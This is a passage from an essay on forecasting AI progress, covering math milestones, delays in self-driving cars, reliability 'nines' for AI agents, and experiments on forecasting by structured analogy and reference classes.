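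The LEAP panel of 2025 did have such an example in MATH. The panellists who cited it were right about FrontierMath, and the sceptic who thought FrontierMath's harder design would slow AI down was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, says that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, it says, AI was solving problems meant only for top experts, and problems that no human had solved would probably be next.

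Todd had expected a longer gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and AI having new ideas. He thought the two might be very different, which was a reasonable and common distinction. The gap turned out to be less than a year. AI solved its first Millennium problem the same month that its FrontierMath score reached 94%.

### How much a milestone reveals

A milestone can be famous and still tell forecasters little that they didn't already know. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes this case about the Olympiad gold medals, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. His scale runs from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the most brutal:

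| What AI did | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Google's AlphaProof solved a problem at the 2024 Olympiad | 40 |
| Google's Deep Think solved a problem from the 2025 American contest, announced in May | 30 |
| OpenAI and Google solved five problems at the 2025 Olympiad | 5 to 25 |
| OpenAI and Google failed on the sixth | 50 |

The contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50 for difficulty, the range where new ability would have shown. AI had already solved harder problems than the five it solved there, and its failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI did find one real advance, which was in reliability. Each model produced five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission per problem.

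Christiano had expected to make a much bigger update. In 2022 he wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He and Epoch AI can both be right, because most of the evidence came before the medal. After AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, Manifold's market already put the chance of gold by 2025 at 69%. Someone who had followed the field since 2022 should have made most of Christiano's update by then, so doubling their odds on the day of the medal would have counted the same evidence twice. Someone who had ignored the field should have made the whole update in July 2025.

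A different objection is that an early solution shows only that the problem was easier than people thought. Häggström regards this as a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, but it is partly right. A problem falls when ability exceeds difficulty, so an early solution is evidence about both. If a forecaster's errors about the two are independent and roughly normal, and AI solves k problems about equally early, the share of the surprise that should go to ability is

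share = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_D² / k)

where σ_A is the forecaster's uncertainty about AI's ability and σ_D the uncertainty about the difficulty of each problem. If the two are equal, half of the surprise from one problem goes to ability, but for five problems the share is five sixths. Misjudging the difficulty of one problem is easy, whereas misjudging five of them in the same direction by chance is not.

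The formula works only if somebody chose the problems in advance. OpenAI's agents tried all six open Millennium problems in September and solved one, probably the easiest of the six for them. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it would be if OpenAI had picked Navier–Stokes alone. Yudkowsky argues, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Riemann proof is different because people had for decades named that problem as the one whose solution would warn of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can say it was singled out afterward because AI found it easy. This is a good reply to the objection about selection, although P versus NP had much the same status and remained open.

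Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted the objection and replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, perhaps finding radically more efficient AI algorithms is "easier than expected" too. In the formula's terms, he is denying that errors about difficulty are independent. If people overrate the difficulty of hard intellectual problems in general, a forecaster should expect other such problems to be solved early, whatever the cause.

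The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence found in August 2026 that AI was well ahead of the January predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and in organising events. No AI was close to planning a wedding for 100 guests on its own. The forecaster also warned that milestones tend to be easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most of what people do. Soares's argument is stronger for AI algorithms, which researchers can test by running them, than for weddings or housework.

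How much of the work AI did also matters. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Alpöge agrees that he chose the direction, but wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

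The Navier–Stokes agents had much less guidance, but there is another reason to doubt their independence. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex for their own work on closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but The Pioneer reports that the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models.

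### An update on P versus NP

P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann announcement, the price on a real-money prediction market for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The odds went from 5:95 to about even, so the traders were treating the news as 19 times likelier if P versus NP was about to fall than if it was not:

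(5 / 95) × 19 = 1

Suppose a trader had thought a Riemann proof in November 2026 was only 2% likely. To justify the factor of 19, the trader must have thought the proof was 20% likely if P versus NP would be solved before 2028 and about 1% likely if it would not. Weighted by the 5% and 95% chances of those two cases, these probabilities average to 2% (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1.05%).

Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, and there are good reasons to think that 1% is too low. Alpöge's proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that had already worked for a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis. P versus NP has no such model to follow, and computer scientists have proved that several of their standard methods cannot settle it. An AI could therefore have proved the Riemann hypothesis even if P versus NP stays open for many years. If the trader puts the chance of the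 proof in that case at 5% instead of 1%, the factor falls from 19 to 4 and the new probability is 17%.

One reason for the new price is that the old price of 5% was too low. Mowshowitz also thinks so, and by then AI had already solved Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other open problems. If the price should have been 15% before the Riemann proof, the odds only have to rise by a factor of 5.7 to reach 50%. The failure of OpenAI's agents on P versus NP in September is weak evidence against the new price, because they failed on the Riemann hypothesis in the same week and it was proved eleven weeks later.

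Nineteen is hard to defend as a response to one proof, but easier as a late response to a whole autumn of proofs. Mowshowitz has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He thinks the market's 16% for a resolution by the end of 2026 is too high and its prices for 2029 and later are too low, so he objects more to how the forecast is spread across years than to its size. P versus NP was still unresolved on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026).

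The same proof should raise the odds of the housework robot by a much smaller factor. If someone gave the robot a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, a factor of 19 would raise that to 83%, which is far too much for a proof about prime numbers. A factor of 1.2, to allow for AI speeding up robotics research, would raise it to 23%.

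## Why self-driving cars came later than predicted

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics but overestimated it in driving. In the 2010s, engineers and carmakers promised self-driving cars within a few years, and they missed nearly all of their target dates. But how late the cars were depends on what counts as arrival, and by one reasonable definition they were only slightly late.

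The optimism had some basis in the races for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In March 2004, the best vehicle got about seven miles into a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. A year and a half later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In November 2007, six finished a 60-mile course through the streets of a disused air base, among other moving cars. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected driverless cars on ordinary roads quite soon.

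### What people promised

Chris Urmson was the technical leader of the team that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, and later ran Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. In a TED talk in March 2015, he said that his elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. This was partly a goal, but it implied a date of around September 2019.

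Carmakers gave dates too. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a driverless Level 4 car working in a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors said in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away.

In this table, "at least" marks cases that were still unfinished in December 2026:

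| Forecast | Closest event so far | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Urmson: no need for a licence by September 2019 | Waymo carries the public without a driver in part of Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.2 |
| The same, if the car has to drive anywhere | None | At least 2.6 |
| Musk: complete autonomy by December 2017 | Tesla gives its first taxi rides without a supervisor in the car, January 2026 | 5 |
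| The same, for cars that customers own | None | At least 5.5 |
| Ford: a Level 4 ride-hailing car in 2021 | None; the company developing it closed in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| General Motors: city robotaxis in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opens to the public in San Francisco, February 2022 | 2 |

Urmson's forecast looks nearly right if the Phoenix service counts, but that service covered only a few suburbs, and a teenager living anywhere else still needed a licence. If arrival is dated to June 2024, when Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco, the ratio is 2.1. If it is dated to the first demonstration, the earliest of the five kinds of date, driverless cars arrived in 2007 at the air base, before anyone in the table made a forecast.

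A ratio of 1.2 turns a ten-year forecast for the housework robot into a date of 2039, and a ratio of 2.6 turns it into about 2052 at the earliest. The second ratio fits the criteria better because they require the robot to work in homes it has never seen, whereas Waymo's cars work in cities that the company has mapped and tested beforehand.

A robotaxi launch is not always permanent. Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A forecaster who uses Cruise's launch to date the milestone is counting a service that no longer exists.

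Musk's promises need different handling because he made so many of them. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) says that Tesla's standard answer about unsupervised driving in customers' cars had been "end of next year" for a decade. Suppose somebody promises a thing within one year, repeats the promise every year, and delivers it ten years after the first promise. The ratios of actual to promised time are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, averaging 5.5. A forecaster who includes all ten counts one late milestone ten times. These yearly promises push the ratio up, whereas stale forecasts pushed the ratio for the Riemann hypothesis towards zero.

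One of Musk's most distant forecasts was among his more accurate ones. In October 2014 he thought that by 2023 people would be able to fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. If Tesla's first unsupervised taxi rides count as meeting that forecast, it took about 1.2 times as long as he expected, although at the end of 2026 owners still can't sleep while their own Teslas drive them.

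In October Tesla changed its date for customers' cars to the middle of 2027. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders that he was 99% confident of driverless operation "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, runs only inside fixed areas, and that each country makes its own rules for driverless cars.

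### The Good Judgment tournaments

Forecasters with no product to sell made better predictions, although they also started out optimistic. *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes two public forecasting tournaments about the car industry, one in 2016 and one from July 2017 to August 2018. The second attracted nearly 1,600 forecasters and had 17 questions, eight of them about self-driving.

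On six of those eight questions, the crowd leaned towards fast progress for the first half of the time the question was open. It gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, then lowered its forecast to zero as the deadline approached. At one point it was 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving self-driving cars in the first half of 2018, but the state received 26. Audi did not sell a car with its Traffic Jam Pilot, which would have let drivers take their eyes off the road in slow traffic, and no company held a California permit for testing without a driver by July.

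When the questions closed, the crowd had settled on the right answer to all 13 questions in the first tournament and 15 of 17 in the second. This measure of accuracy is lenient because forecasters can often see the answer coming in the last few weeks. But it does show that the crowd was willing to change its mind, while Tesla's forecasts for most of the decade showed no such willingness.

One of the two misses came from the question's wording. The question was whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. The crowd's forecast started at about 75% and had fallen to 15% when the question resolved as "yes" in March. The rules counted rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider programme and allowed a safety operator in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. Most people would not call that a driverless service open to the public. A service that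 fit the usual meaning of those words opened two and a half years later, so the forecasters at 15% had judged the state of the cars correctly but lost points because they were wrong about the rules.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is now a large but expensive business. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In October 2026, Waymo said it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Most are in California, where *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates about 357,000 a week in September from the state regulator's data.

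Tesla's service is newer, and its start is harder to date. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and some cars began running without one in January 2026. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that unsupervised driving appeared to have begun. Tesla now runs unsupervised taxis in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but keeps a safety driver in its cars around San Francisco. By October, its taxis had covered 3.3 million miles unsupervised, about a tenth of what Waymo drove in California in the third quarter alone.

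Baidu's Apollo Go service in China had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, so a list of only American milestones leaves out a substantial part of the record.

All of these cars still rely on some human help. Waymo's staff helped its cars remotely 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. That is about four times per 100 rides, although some of the help went to cars without passengers. If each instance of help counted as a failure, as in the housework test, Waymo's rides would be just within the 5% limit.

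### The cost of another nine

Driving is mostly easy, and the difficulty lies in situations that are individually rare, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If there were 1,000 such situations, each occurring on average once every million miles, a car would meet one about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles, it would still not have met about 370 of them, and it would be meeting one for the first time about every 2,700 miles. The real list is much longer, and some situations on it are far rarer.

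A company can test a car with many such gaps as long as a person sits ready to take over. To remove that person, it needs evidence that dangerous failures are very rare. If a car fails with probability p in each mile, the chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the company to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, that chance has to be no more than 5%, so

n ≈ 3 / p

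A car that fails less than once in 10,000 miles must therefore drive about 30,000 miles without a failure to show it. Engineers call each tenfold improvement another "nine", because going from 99% to 99.9% reliability adds a nine to the figure. Each nine requires ten times as many miles as the one before. With 100 test cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year, the testing takes this long:

| Miles per failure | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
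|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 11 days |
| 1 million | 3 million | Nearly 4 months |
| 10 million | 30 million | 3 years |
| 100 million | 300 million | 30 years |

American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a company that wanted to match them on deaths alone would need a mileage near the bottom of the table. In a similar calculation in 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation arrived at 275 million miles. That assumes the car never fails. If it does, the engineers have to change the software and, strictly, should start counting the miles again.

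In practice, companies also rely on simulation, tests with staged hazards, and minor collisions, which happen often enough to measure. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, counting even the slightest contact. It also has far more cars than a test fleet. It drove 33.3 million miles in the state that quarter, and at that rate it would cover 300 million in a little over two years. But it could build a fleet that large only after it had removed the drivers, and progress was slow in the early years, when it had few cars and little evidence.

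The table also suggests why demonstrations mislead. A car that needs help once in 1,000 miles will usually complete a half-hour ride without needing help, so a visitor usually can't distinguish it from a car that is a thousand times safer.

### Money, rules and cities

Cost was an obstacle as well as reliability. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no passenger. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Few companies could have sustained this spending for so long, and Ford and General Motors closed their programs for financial as well as technical reasons.

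The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a white paper produced with Boston Consulting Group, acknowledges that earlier forecasts had driverless cars everywhere in the 2020s. It expects only about 4% of new personal cars to have Level 4 features in 2035, and 7.5% even after a technological breakthrough. One reason is price, since a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches costs less than $700, but Level 3 and 4 systems cost $7,000 to $10,000. The white paper treats unfavourable regulation, perhaps after a serious accident, as the biggest threat to its forecast.

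Regulators approve driverless service one place at a time. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026, six years after the first driverless rides in Phoenix. Waymo had to stop using freeways for more than two months that summer, and its rides in California fell. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates that in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, but about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. Expansion can be quick once a city is open. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this growth happened within a single week in October.

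These obstacles matter to a forecast only if they affect whether its criteria are met. Regulation and price determine how many people ride in driverless cars, but the housework test needs only one robot and 50 volunteers, and it requires no licence. A forecaster estimating when a robot will pass that test should include a delay based on how long self-driving cars took to become reliable, but leave out most of the delay in their spread from city to city.

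### The panel's forecast for taxis

The forecasts that FRI's LEAP panel made in 2025 seem to have been too optimistic, even though it was well known by then that self-driving cars had come later than predicted. According to FRI, the experts' median forecast was that self-driving cars would provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024.

Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024, and that number has more than tripled in two years. If the total number of ride-hailing trips had stayed the same, self-driving cars' share of them would now be about 0.9%. The share is probably a little lower because the market has grown, and Tesla's small fleet doesn't change it much. Waymo's rides have slightly less than doubled each year, and at that pace the share would be about 1.4% in the middle of 2027.

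The average share in 2027 would have to be about eight times the present share to match the experts' figure, but only slightly more than double it to match Mayland's 2.2%. Waymo's recent growth in California has been slower than that, with rides up 50% in the year to September. Tesla could still grow faster than expected, since it had nearly 2,000 taxis registered in Texas by early December and can build more quickly.

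The same panel's median forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem was about twelve years too late, so its members weren't simply optimistic or pessimistic about AI. As Mayland had suspected, they seem to have expected mathematics and driving to advance at more similar speeds than the two fields did.

### Is driving a model for AI agents?

Some researchers think AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, will follow the same path as driverless cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team for five years, argued this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. He had taken a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, and a decade later self-driving cars were still unfinished. He described progress as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to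 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines while he was there. He expected agents to need about a decade to become dependable colleagues. He said the stakes are high in software too, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was similarly sceptical. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded it every New Year since. He was right that the carmakers' dates were far too early. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let people choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo was doing this for anyone in San Francisco by 2024, which makes the forecast ratio less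 than 0.5. In his scorecards, Brooks stresses how much the cars depend on remote staff, and a strict judge could argue on those grounds that the prediction hasn't yet failed. On the ordinary reading, he overcorrected for the hype and was wrong by at least seven years.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI can learn many jobs well only by doing them in the world, and that where mistakes are dangerous, people will allow this only in small steps. Each step produces the evidence for the next, as Waymo's did. On this view, better models shorten the wait less than one might hope, because collecting experience safely is slow.

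The main objection is that most digital work tolerates errors. A car can't take back a collision, but an agent can run a program, see that it fails and write another. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts and a test identifies the successes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Retrying has raised the success rate from 50% to 99.9% without any improvement in the agent. Mathematics is the extreme case, since a computer can check each proof and thousands of failed attempts harm nobody.

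Retrying works only when checking the result is easy and failure is harmless. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account or deletes the only copy of a file, another attempt won't fix the mistake, just as it wouldn't after a car crash. Attempts by the same agent are also not independent, because it may misunderstand the task in the same way every time. In housework, a robot can refold a towel many times, but it can't retry after dropping and breaking a glass.

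In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared how fast AI's time horizon was growing in several fields. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. For driving, METR used Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars went before the driver had to step in. Horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming were doubling roughly every two to six months, and METR has since found continued fast growth in software. Tesla's driving horizon was doubling only about every 20 months.

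A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings, so one more nine takes about five and a half years at Tesla's pace and 13 months at one doubling every four months. METR's figure for driving comes from one company, whose cars rely on cameras and a small onboard computer, and the owners who send in reports may not be typical. Karpathy recalls two or three nines in five years, which would be about twice as fast or more. Even so, these problems don't easily explain such a large gap between driving and software.

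The comparison doesn't refute Karpathy, because METR's horizon is the length of tasks that the AI fails half the time. If an agent fails at a constant rate, its horizon for 99.9% success is 693 times shorter than its horizon for 50%. An agent with a 24-hour horizon at 50% would therefore reach 99.9% success only on tasks of about two minutes. Raising its 99.9% horizon to 24 hours would take 9.4 doublings, which is about three years at one doubling every four months and nearly sixteen years at Tesla's pace.

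## Judging how alike two capabilities are

Karpathy and his critics agree on most of the facts about driverless cars but disagree about whether AI agents are like them. Arguments of that kind often go unresolved. In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato reasons that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, and wants his companion to analyse life and death the same way. The companion replies that they are different things, and Plato accuses him of pointing out differences only to avoid the obvious generalisation. Anyone comparing two AI capabilities can likewise insist that they are alike or point to differences to reject the comparison. Researchers have tested some less subjective ways of judging likeness.

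### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had turned out, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong (2004) set out in the working version of the paper:

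1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert notes how each case resembles the target and differs from it, rates the likeness from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome closest to what happened in that case.
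5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule, which here was to adopt the outcome of the highest-rated case.

For the takeover bid, one expert recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank case pointed to a takeover at about the original price, so that became the forecast. The accuracy figures are averages across the eight conflicts:

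| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after rating their cases | 42% |
| The fixed rule, using each expert's closest case | 46% |
| Four other rules, using all the cases | 39–40% |

Experience alone improved accuracy little. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that undergraduates scored 29% in a related study by the same researchers. Applying the rule was more accurate than letting experts override the cases they had just listed. Experts did this in 22 forecasts and were right in only 25% of them, whereas the rule would have been right in 45%.

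The rule did best, at 60%, for experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts. The main result is also less certain than it seems. The two groups may have differed, because experts chose whether to take part and the procedure took more effort. Excluding the dam dispute, which accounts for much of the gap, the averages are 39% with the procedure and 29% without it.

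Film executives have many more past cases to draw on than diplomats do, but they may not use them. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major studio said he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue and had never used more than two.

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that forming a whole reference class of private-equity investments worked better than relying on a few familiar cases. In a similar experiment described in McKinsey Quarterly, a private-equity team worked through the steps of a current investment and expected a return of about 50%. The team then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that its forecast was more than double what the most similar ones had returned. The comparison does not show what the investment eventually earned.

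Their second study was about films. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain that ordinary filmgoers read a brief summary of each of 19 new films, covering its plot and stars, and rated how similar it was to earlier releases. The researchers then took a weighted average:

forecast revenue = Σ sᵢrᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the likeness of an earlier film and rᵢ is its revenue. Suppose three earlier films with likeness ratings of 8, 4 and 2 earned $50 million, $100 million and $200 million. The forecast is $86 million, whereas an executive who used only the closest film would say $50 million. On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and the method was particularly good at spotting films that would earn little.

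The closest case alone gave the best forecasts for conflicts, while a weighted average of many cases did best for films. The difference probably comes from what people were forecasting. Revenue is a number, so an overestimate from one film can cancel an underestimate from another, but outcomes such as a strike and a settlement can't be averaged. The filmgoers were also given earlier releases to rate, while the conflict experts had to recall cases from memory, and their second and third cases may have been poor ones. Forecast ratios are numbers too, which favours a weighted average, but there are only a handful of well-documented AI milestones to average, compared with hundreds of films.

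### Training people to use comparison classes

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which the project randomly assigned forecasters to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training covered reference classes (also called comparison classes), averaging several estimates, and common biases.

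The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. Trained forecasters beat the control group every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the first year, the project also tried a different course, which taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. That course improved scores by 11% without any lesson on comparison classes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training helps, but it can't show that teaching comparison classes caused the improvement.

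Chang and colleagues looked at which of ten principles the trained forecasters said they had used in the fourth year. Using comparison classes was the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy, although forecasters reported using them in only about one explanation in twelve. These self-reports are weak evidence of how people actually reasoned, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call them "far from decisive". They trained a program to detect comparison classes in what forecasters had written, and applied it to 69,263 explanations from the same tournaments. Forecasters who used more comparison classes tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.18 among paid online workers in a later tournament.

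A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of the correlation may reflect diligence, since people who write longer explanations also mention more past cases, although length alone predicted accuracy less well. The finding is still useful because it agrees with the result from the ticked boxes and doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

### How far this carries over to AI

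None of the questions in these experiments were about when a machine would first do something. Only 15 of the 399 questions in the tournament with paid workers fell under technology, and Karvetski and colleagues give a nuclear accident and a telecoms merger as examples. The questions stayed open for about three months on average. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable two years ahead but much less so at five or ten. He concludes that the results are not direct evidence about long-range AI questions. He would still use the outside view more, because the good forecasting habits seem general. People who were accurate on one kind of geopolitical question also tended to be accurate on others.

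In 2005, Yudkowsky thought no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view, which he believed required nearly independent cases drawn from the same distribution. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that people make useful comparisons under much weaker conditions. He suggested looking at past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before them.

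Hanson is right that films are not identically distributed either, and the filmgoers' ratings still helped. Yudkowsky's condition matters more for how confident a forecaster can be. Someone forecasting AI can reasonably borrow the experiments' procedure of listing several cases, rating them before forecasting, and sticking to a rule, but has no reason to expect the same gain in accuracy.

### Features that plausibly govern speed

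Filmgoers can rate two films from a summary because they have seen plenty of films. Few people have that sort of feel for AI capabilities, so it helps to break likeness into features. Each of these seven has a plausible reason behind it, and each has at least one past milestone that doesn't fit:

- Automatically checkable answers: if a program can mark every attempt, an AI can learn from millions of them and retry until one works. The Navier–Stokes proof fits. ChatGPT doesn't. It could write a decent school essay years before researchers expected, and no program can reliably mark an essay.
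- Practice in simulation: simulated attempts are cheap and can run faster than real time. AlphaGo's games against itself fit. Angry Birds is already software and keeps its own score, yet AI missed the 2016 survey's date for beating people at it.
- Available data: with enough records of people doing a task, an AI can begin by imitating them, as AlphaGo did with games from the KGS server. Driving is a counterexample, since carmakers could record all the ordinary miles they wanted and were late anyway.
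- Cost of a failure: where mistakes hurt people, developers have to show reliability first, as they did with driving. But failure costs nothing in an Atari game, and AI was late at learning those in 20 minutes.
- Physical action: robots learn at the speed of real objects, which break and wear out. Folding laundry, which is overdue, fits. Telephone banking requires no physical action and was late too.
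- Investment: more people and computing power bring a date forward, especially if they arrive after the forecast. This fits Go and the Mathematical Olympiad. It doesn't fit driving, where several large companies increased their spending after 2015 and still missed their dates.
- Need for permission: Waymo had to wait for California's regulator before expanding to new cities. Yet Arizona had welcomed tests of driverless cars since 2015, and Waymo took until 2020 to open to the public there, so permission doesn't explain the wait for the first service.

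These features affect how long a capability takes to arrive, whereas a forecast ratio measures how far that time differs from the forecast. People who forecast robot housework know that the robot has to touch things, so a ten-year forecast presumably includes time for that. Physical action raises the ratio only if people underestimate how much time it adds. They may well underestimate it, because of Moravec's paradox, but a forecaster who adds ten years for the difficulty of handling dishes and then gives driving extra weight for the same reason counts the difficulty twice.

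### Rating three milestones against the housework robot

The order of the steps matters more than the exact scale:

1. Write down the features, and what a high or low rating means for each, before looking up any dates or forecast ratios.
2. Rate the target and every milestone on each feature, taking each milestone's field as it stood when people made the forecasts.
3. Have at least five people do this separately, and use the median rating. Discussion gained nothing in the conflict experiment, where experts who worked alone were right 44% of the time and those who collaborated 42%.
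4. Turn the ratings into likeness scores by a rule fixed in advance, and use the scores as weights when computing a date.

Green and Armstrong excluded eight responses because the experts had recognised the disguised conflicts. Raters would recognise AlphaGo under any disguise, which is a reason to ask them about specific features rather than overall likeness. Knowing that AlphaGo came early doesn't change the answer to "Could a program tell who had won?", but it may change how a rater answers "Is Go like housework?"

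The table shows one set of ratings, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). A panel would probably move several of them by a point:

| Feature | Housework robot, 2026 | Go, 2014 | Competition mathematics, 2021 | Driving, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Practice works in simulation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Plenty of data | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Failure is costly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
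| Physical action | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Investment could still grow several times over | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Needs permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Likeness to the robot, out of 28 | | 10 | 12 | 16 |

A milestone scores 4 points on a feature if its rating equals the robot's, and loses a point for each step of difference:

likeness = Σ (4 − |robot's rating − milestone's rating|)

Driving gets 3 for physical action because a car moves among people but has to avoid touching anything, while a housework robot has to grip wet plates and soft towels. The robot gets 0 for permission because the test needs only volunteers.

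Driving scores as the closest of the three, though less clearly than one might expect, partly because Go and mathematics get full marks in the permission row for not needing permission, like the robot. The choice of features can affect the weights more than the ratings do. Without the permission row, Go scores 6 out of 24, mathematics 8 and driving 15, which raises driving's weight from 1.6 times Go's to 2.5 times.

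Go and competition mathematics also have almost the same ratings, scoring 26 out of 28 for similarity to each other. If they count as separate cases, together they have 58% of the total weight and outweigh driving, the closest match. If they count as one case with their average score of 11, driving has 59%. Combining them seems fairer, since both mostly illustrate fast progress where a computer can run and mark the attempts.

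One weakness of adding up points is that a good rating on one feature can make up for a bad one on another, which isn't always true of real projects. A robot project with unlimited data might still stall because the robot breaks too many glasses. If one bottleneck determines when a capability arrives, the forecaster should look for a milestone that had the same bottleneck and give less weight to the total.

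### Features chosen in hindsight

One objection is that the people who proposed all seven features already knew how Go, mathematics and driving had turned out. Someone who is free to choose any feature can always find one that explains the outcomes.

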